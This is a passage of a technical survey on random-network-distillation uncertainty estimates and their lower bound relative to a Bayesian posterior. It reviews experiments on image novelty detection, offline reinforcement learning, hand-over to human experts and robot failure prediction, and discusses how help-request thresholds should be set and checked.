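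Suppose there is one product (n = 1), β = 1, and a new input function u* at a location that the training data cover. Suppose also that the variance of B(u*) given its values on the training functions is 0.36. The grouping argument then guarantees a variance of 0.36 times the square of the trunk's combined output. The guaranteed variance is 3.24 if that output is 3, and 0.0036 if it is 0.1. The trunk's output depends on the labels, so the labels can shrink the guaranteed variance close to zero.

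This can be the right behaviour. One test problem is a reaction–diffusion equation whose solutions are always zero at the edges. If the trunk learns to output zero there, all members correctly predict zero for every input function. But the trunk would also learn to output zero at a location where the training solutions just happened to be zero. The ensemble would then predict zero with no uncertainty, even for a new input function whose solution is not zero there.

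Yang and colleagues' evidence that their estimates are conservative is therefore empirical. They plot prediction error against estimated uncertainty and find that both tend to be high for the same functions. In the reaction–diffusion problem, the worst prediction had a relative error of 5.5%, and its uncertainty was much higher than in the other examples they show. The plot shows that the uncertainty ranks the predictions sensibly, but it doesn't compare that uncertainty with a Bayesian posterior's.

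They also varied β and found similar results for values around 1, with much more cautious estimates at β = 10. The simpler sum βf + h behaves similarly. At infinite width, its variance in the one-point example is (1 + β²) × 0.3625, which is about 0.37 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 1 and 37 at β = 10. The variance stays near 0.36 when β is small because the trainable network's initialisation still contributes variance. The part guaranteed at any width is only 0.36β², or 0.0036 at β = 0.1.

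Training the networks in parallel makes these ensembles more practical than their size might suggest. Training 512 of the small networks this way on one graphics processor took about 19 minutes, compared with 49 seconds for a single network.

### Uncertainty about long-run value

An agent in a familiar state can still be unsure of the outcome, because its plan may lead to states it has never seen. RND's error is low in the familiar state because RND doesn't take later states into account. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) extends the copying method to the value function, which gives the expected sum of future rewards for an action, discounted by a factor γ per step.

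The method treats a fixed random network g as if it were a value function and derives the rewards that would produce it. For a step from x to x′, where each stands for a state, an action and a code for the policy, the reward is g(x) − γg(x′). A second network u then learns from these rewards by temporal-difference learning, which trains u(x) towards the reward plus γu(x′). The uncertainty is the squared difference between u and g.

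Suppose the data contain a step from x₁ to x₂ but no step from x₂, and let γ = 0.7. If the networks are lookup tables, training makes u(x₁) equal to g(x₁) − 0.7g(x₂) + 0.7u(x₂). The error at x₁ is therefore 0.7 times the error at x₂, even though x₁ is in the training data. If the entries of both tables start as independent Gaussians with variance 1, the expected squared error is 2 at x₂ and 0.98 at x₁.

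Zanger and colleagues prove that, at infinite width, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks trained on the real rewards. They also show that M outputs match an ensemble of M + 1 networks, as in RND. The proof assumes a fixed dataset and policy, and requires the matrix Θ(X, X) − γΘ(X′, X) to be positive definite so that training converges. Whether this condition holds depends on the steps in the data, and temporal-difference learning sometimes diverges in practice.

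One experiment tested the method on an agent that had to open a door of a given colour in a small grid world. The agent learned from a fixed dataset. The policy that collected it was competent when the target door was on the south or west wall and acted on a random network otherwise. Before each attempt, the agent could reject four of six target colours. On the largest grids, the average return was 3.39 with random rejection, 2.25 with ordinary RND, 6.53 with an ensemble of 35 networks with added random functions, and 6.72 with the new method. The intervals for the last two overlap, so one pair of networks did about as well as 35. Rejection depends only on which task has the highest uncertainty, so the scores don't show whether the estimates are large enough.

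A bound relative to a posterior follows from Lemma 1, though not from the equality with an ensemble alone. The invented rewards are the network u's only source of information about g. Its expected squared error is therefore at least the posterior variance of a Bayesian whose prior over value functions has kernel κ and who knows every difference g(x) − γg(x′) in the data exactly. At infinite width, the ensemble variance satisfies the same bound, because it is the expected error of a linear rule applied to those differences. In the lookup-table example, this Bayesian's variance at x₁ is 1 − 1/1.49, or about 0.33, while the ensemble variance is 0.49.

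This Bayesian can be far too certain when transitions are random. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the data contain both outcomes. The Bayesian can then compute the exact difference between g at A and g at B from the invented rewards. If the value at A is known, so is the value at B, and the posterior variance at B is zero. Real rewards don't determine such a difference, because the action's value depends only on the average over the two outcomes. The real value at B could be almost anything, but the bound would guarantee only that the expected error there is at least zero.

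## What do experiments show, and what does the guarantee give a system that asks for help?

Proposition 1 concerns the size of an uncertainty estimate. Most experiments instead test whether unfamiliar inputs get higher estimates than familiar ones. A system that asks for help when its estimate exceeds a fixed threshold depends on both the size of the estimates and their ranking.

### Unfamiliar photographs

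Ciosek and colleagues trained networks with M = 512 outputs on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then compared the uncertainty estimates on new photographs from those four classes with the estimates on unfamiliar images, which were either photographs from the withheld classes or pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

The experiments scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The other methods included plain deep ensembles and ensembles with adversarial training, in which the networks also learn from images altered slightly to increase the networks' error.

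With B = 1, random priors scored between 0.95 and 1.00, plain ensembles between 0.82 and 0.88, and adversarially trained ensembles 0.96. This comparison disadvantages ensembles, because with a single network there is no disagreement between networks to measure, and the uncertainty has to come from that network's class probabilities. With B = 10 the gap nearly closed, and on the house numbers adversarially trained ensembles scored 0.99 and random priors 0.97. The abstract's claim that random priors outperform deep ensembles in practice is therefore well supported for one pair of networks, but much less so for ten.

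Differences between values this close to 1 can still matter. If the uncertainty estimates for familiar and unfamiliar images are, on some scale, normally distributed with the same spread, a system that has to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images also flags some of the familiar ones.

| AUROC | Familiar images flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.97 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

Under this assumption, a system with a score of 0.97 would ask for help on familiar images about three times as often as one with 0.99.

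Ciosek and colleagues also tested whether predictions become more accurate as the estimated uncertainty falls, which they call calibration. For each level of uncertainty, they computed the accuracy on all images below it. The test images came from all ten classes, so a network trained on only four could not classify the other six correctly. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy over all images can't exceed 40%, and much of the improvement at low uncertainty comes from excluding images of the six withheld classes. Accuracy rose roughly steadily as uncertainty fell for every method except the ensemble of one network. The curves for random priors were the smoothest, and using more pairs improved them only slightly.

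The predictors had not fitted their prior networks well on the four-class set, so Ciosek and colleagues repeated the tests with only 75 training images, which the predictors could fit almost exactly. The results followed the same pattern.

All these tests depend only on the order of the estimates. None compares an estimate with a computed posterior variance, so none tests Proposition 1. They do provide evidence that the estimates put these images in a sensible order, which the proposition doesn't cover.

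### Unfamiliar actions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything out. It tends to overestimate the value of actions that the records don't contain. One remedy, called anti-exploration, subtracts a novelty bonus from the estimated value of each action, so the agent stays close to the recorded actions.

Rezaeifar and colleagues had reported that RND's error was no use for this because it hardly separated recorded actions from unfamiliar ones. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on data from a simulated two-legged walker, computing the error for recorded actions, for the same actions with increasing amounts of random noise, and for entirely random actions. This time, RND's error separated these actions about as well as a trained ensemble of 25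 value networks did.

Nikulin and colleagues searched the earlier code for an explanation and found one difference: the predictor had two layers fewer than the prior network. Ciosek and colleagues advise making the predictor at least as large as the prior. Nikulin and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion, because the settings behind the published results were not listed, but the explanation fits the theory. A predictor that is too small leaves a large excess in the uncertainty estimates for recorded actions, which brings them closer to the estimates for unfamiliar ones. The lower bound holds in both the failed experiment and the successful one.

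A predictor can also be too large for this purpose. On inputs that are short lists of numbers rather than images, Nikulin and colleagues found that a predictor larger than the prior sometimes matched the prior's outputs on unfamiliar inputs too, so they made the two networks the same size. One possible explanation is that the random network is too easy to extrapolate to be a cautious prior. By Proposition 1, if the expected error is low on inputs that people would call unfamiliar, the posterior variance there is low as well. A low error from a single prior and predictor could also be luck.

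Good separation was still not enough to train a good agent. The agent has to find actions with a low bonus by following the bonus's gradient, and it couldn't do this with the usual prior network, which takes in the state and the action as one list. To isolate the problem, Nikulin and colleagues trained an agent without any estimate of future rewards, so that it mainly had to minimise the bonus. The bonus for its actions stayed well above the bonus for the recorded actions, and in some runs its actions moved further away from the recorded ones. Among the designs they tried, only a prior network that uses the state to scale and shift the values in a hidden layer solved this.

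With that prior, the agent performed comparably to methods with up to 50 value networks. The average score across six tasks, with three runs each, ranged from 67.3 to 99.9 depending only on how the predictor combined the state with the action. Proposition 1 holds for every predictor, so it can't be used to choose between such designs.

An agent that minimises the bonus searches for inputs with low reported uncertainty, and this search can undo the guarantee, as explained earlier. The agent could find an unfamiliar action at which the two networks happen to agree. In this experiment, the agent's actions moved towards the recorded ones as the bonus fell, so it does not seem to have relied on such chance agreement.

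*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* identifies a different main weakness in RND, its inconsistent bonuses. It reports good results for its version with several targets, both in exploration and on the same family of offline tasks. Inconsistency matters more for a system with a threshold than for an exploring agent, because the system may ask for help in one state and act alone in another that is just as new.

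### Handing control to a person

Biré and colleagues tested their hand-over scheme on a racing game, a maze game and a simulated running robot. To allow many repetitions, they replaced the human expert with a program that already performed the task well. The table compares the scheme with an ensemble method that calls the expert when its members disagree or when their average action differs from the expert's.

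| Task and method | Success rate | Hand-overs | Expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, random network | 94% | 368 | 28 minutes |
| Racing, ensemble | 95% | 2,785 | 52 minutes |
| Racing, ensemble with minimum expert time | 94% | 77 | 30 minutes |
| Maze, random network | 72% | 1,214 | 27 minutes |
| Maze, ensemble | 63% | 2,871 | 86 minutes |
| Maze, ensemble with minimum expert time | 71% | 2,034 | 80 minutes |

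Under the minimum expert time rule, the expert keeps control until the measure has stayed low for a set number of steps. Biré and colleagues' scheme includes this rule, and removing it raised the running robot's hand-overs from 708 to 1,985. When the ensemble also used the rule, it needed fewer hand-overs than the random network in the racing game. In the maze, its success rate almost matched the random network's, but it still needed about two thirds more hand-overs. The rule therefore accounts for the whole difference in hand-overs in the racing game and about half of it in the maze. The random network itself does save expert time in the maze, because the ensemble method needs the expert's action at every step for its comparison.

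In a smaller trial of the racing game with a human expert, the scheme performed about as well as letting the expert decide when to take over. It used a similar number of demonstrations but took less of the expert's time, because the expert didn't have to watch the car while it drove itself.

These results show that the error can be used to choose useful moments for collecting training data, but not how often the car should have asked for help and didn't. In the paper's illustration of a hand-over, the estimate rises above the threshold only after the car hits a wall. A late hand-over is good enough for training a game character, which can learn from the expert how to get back on the track. Biré and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the expert to take control immediately, which may be impossible or dangerous in other applications, and they suggest warning the expert in advance.

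### Predicting that a robot will fail

A robot that could predict its own failures would be able to ask for help before they happened. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) evaluates failure detectors by three measures. The true positive rate is the share of failed attempts in which the detector raises an alarm at any point, and the true negative rate is the share of successful attempts without an alarm. The detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed attempt.

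In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested RND on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table. The random network and the predictor both received the output of the robot's image encoder, which was already trained and stayed frozen, so the lower bound still applies. The predictor learned from 50 successful attempts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

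On average, RND caught 89% of the failures but also raised an alarm in 55% of the successful attempts. Part of the reason is that an unfamiliar situation doesn't always lead to failure. In one simulated task, a robot arm pushed blocks into boxes. It succeeded in 89% of 100 attempts with the usual blocks and boxes, and in 57% of 300 attempts with altered ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 300 altered attempts and none of the others. It would catch 129 of the 140 failures (92%) but also raise an alarm in 171 of the 260 successes (66%). On this task, RND caught 92% of the failures and raised an alarm in 74% of the successes.

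Many of RND's false alarms may therefore have correctly detected unfamiliar situations that the robot could handle. Replacing RND's error with an exact posterior variance wouldn't remove these false alarms, because that variance measures how much the data leave undetermined, not whether the robot will fail.

Römer and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction. In the simplest version, they record the highest score in each successful attempt of a calibration set, then choose a threshold that a new successful attempt of the same kind will exceed with probability at most δ. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. They point out that limiting missed failures would require examples of failure, which their method is designed to do without.

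The limit on false alarms holds only for attempts like those in the calibration set, and only if the predictor hasn't trained on the calibration attempts. Römer and colleagues used the same attempts to train and calibrate, and found that this worked well in their experiments, but their figures for RND alone suggest otherwise. In the task of pushing a T-shaped object, about 60 of the successful test attempts used the usual object and about 44 an altered one. RND raised an alarm in 69% of all these successes, or about 71. Even if all 44 successes with an altered object triggered an alarm, at least 27 of the 60 with the usual object did too. That is about 45%, while δ was never above 10%.

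A threshold set using the predictor's own training inputs would be too low, because the posterior variance is zero at those inputs but positive at new ones, even those similar to the training data. The system would then ask for help when it doesn't need to, but the low threshold wouldn't make it miss failures.

Römer and colleagues reduced the false alarms by adding a second signal, which measures how much the robot's planned actions vary when it plans several times from the same observation. The table gives averages over the five tasks for different ways of combining the two signals.

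| Raise an alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Constant | 59% | 87% |
| Both signals are high | Varies during the attempt | 91% | 65% |
| Either signal is high | Constant | 93% | 43% |
| Either signal is high | Varies during the attempt | 100% | 5% |

The constant thresholds come from conformal prediction, which limits false alarms, while the varying thresholds have no such limit. When an alarm requires both signals, the constant thresholds miss 41% of the failures and the varying ones miss 9%.

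Requiring both signals also loses the benefit Proposition 1 could have offered. A state with a very high posterior variance may correctly get a high error from RND, but the robot will still continue if its planned actions are consistent. If either signal is enough, a high error always triggers a request for help. Römer and colleagues recommend this second rule where failures could endanger people.

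*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine failure scores, including an RND error computed from the robot's observations and planned actions together. The simulated tests used four tasks, each with and without a bump to the camera, and two measures of accuracy, giving 16 comparisons. RND was among the best three scores in 10 of these and came first in two. On a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills, it was among the best three in 8 of 12 comparisons and came first in none.

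This ranking doesn't carry over to other experiments. Römer and colleagues tested a version of RND adapted from the same earlier method, and it detected only 43% of failures. The tasks, thresholds and network details all differed, so it's hard to say which caused the different result.

On the real robot, Xu and colleagues also compared thresholds calibrated in the usual setting with thresholds calibrated separately in each new one. With thresholds from the usual setting, most scores raised alarms in far too many attempts that started from a new situation, such as a crumpled towel, and sometimes in nearly all the successful ones. They note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Recalibrating requires successful attempts in the new situation, and a robot that has just encountered it has none.

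### Asking when the estimate exceeds a threshold

An estimate that is never below the posterior variance makes a system ask for help wherever that variance exceeds its threshold λ. The system also makes needless requests in states where the posterior variance is below λ but the estimate is above it. With λ = 0.30, a state with a posterior variance of 0.05 triggers a needless request if the estimate exceeds that variance by more than 0.25.

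This reasoning does not determine how to set the threshold λ. The robot and driving systems all derive it from estimates on familiar data. This solves the problem of the prior's arbitrary scale, because rescaling the outputs of both networks also rescales the threshold and leaves the decisions unchanged.

However, the threshold now depends on how well the predictor has learned. Biré and colleagues set λ to a multiple of the mean error on the training data, and twice that error worked best in all three of their tasks. In the earlier example of a partly trained predictor with one training point, where r is the share of the training output still to learn, the expected error at that point is r². Setting the threshold to twice the mean error therefore gives 2r².

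| Share still to learn (r) | Threshold (2r²) | Error at correlation 0.8 | Error at correlation 0 | Where the system asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.00 | Both test points |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.00 | Both test points |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 1.00 | Only at correlation 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 1.00 | Nowhere |

Every error in the table is at least the posterior variance, and the errors in each row rank the three points correctly. But if the predictor is badly trained, the system never asks for help, even where the data give no information. If the predictor is perfectly trained, the threshold is zero and the system asks everywhere except at the training point. Setting the threshold on held-out familiar inputs would fix the second problem but not the first, because a predictor that fits its training inputs badly will usually do no better on similar new ones.

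The lower bound is most useful when the measured error on familiar data is low. Suppose almost all estimates on held-out familiar inputs are below 0.10 and the deployer sets λ = 0.10. The system then rarely asks for help on familiar inputs, and, leaving sampling error aside, it asks wherever the posterior variance is above 0.10. If the familiar estimates instead go up to 1.1 and the deployer raises λ to match, the bound guarantees a request only where the posterior variance exceeds 1.1. With a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance is never that high, so the bound doesn't guarantee any requests.

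### When the novel state gets the lower estimate

The excess can also give a familiar state a higher uncertainty estimate than a novel one. Suppose the familiar state has a posterior variance of 0.05 and an excess of 0.50, while the novel state has a posterior variance of 0.40 and no excess. The expected estimates are then 0.55 for the familiar state and 0.40 for the novel one, and both satisfy Proposition 1.

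| Threshold λ | Familiar state (0.55) | Novel state (0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Asks needlessly | Asks |
| 0.50 | Asks needlessly | Acts alone |
| 0.60 | Acts alone | Acts alone |

A Bayesian with a threshold of 0.30 would ask for help only in the novel state, but no threshold on these estimates produces that behavior. A deployer who finds the system asking repeatedly about familiar states will raise λ to at least 0.55, and the system will then act alone in the novel state. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only ensures a request where the posterior variance is above λ. But the deployer raised λ to stop needless requests, without deciding that a posterior variance of 0.40 was acceptable.

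The order of the two states changes only if the familiar state's excess is larger than the novel state's by more than 0.35, the gap between their posterior variances. Uneven training can produce a difference that large. In the earlier example of a predictor that forgets, training on a second state raised the expected error at the first from 0 to 0.52, although a Bayesian would have had no uncertainty left there.

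The AUROC scores on photographs suggest that such reversals were uncommon for the networks and images tested, even though the predictors had a large training error on the four-class set. An agent that keeps training on its most recent data is more prone to forgetting, and the CIFAR-10 experiments don't cover that case because their training sets were fixed.

### What a deployer would have to measure

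The easiest measurement is the estimate on held-out familiar inputs, as suggested earlier. It should cover each kind of familiar input separately, because a high excess on one kind can raise a threshold that applies to all of them.

A deployer can also check the estimate directly against the posterior variance without further training, at least on a small training set such as the 75 images. The deployer draws 20 new random networks with 512 outputs each, which gives 10,240 random functions, and records each function's values at the 75 training images and at one test image. A linear regression then predicts the value at the test image from the other 75. The variance of the residuals estimates σ²_X(x*) for noise-free labels, with a random error of 1% to 2%, or somewhat more because the outputs of one network share hidden layers.

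For a large training set, the deployer could run the regression on only the few hundred training images most similar to the test image. Leaving out data cannot lower the posterior variance, so an uncertainty estimate above the variance from this subset is also above the variance from the full set. If the estimate is below the subset variance, the check is inconclusive.

Neither measurement shows whether the system asks for help when it is about to make a mistake. To find out, the deployer has to let it fail, or nearly fail, in situations unlike its training data and count how often it asked first. This takes many failures. In the chair-pushing task of Römer and colleagues, the combined detector caught every failure, but 20 attempts with a success rate of 67% contain only about seven failures. A detector that misses 35% of failures would still catch seven in a row about 5% of the time. Showing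 with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 failures, all of them caught. Each request would also have to come early enough for a person to act on it.
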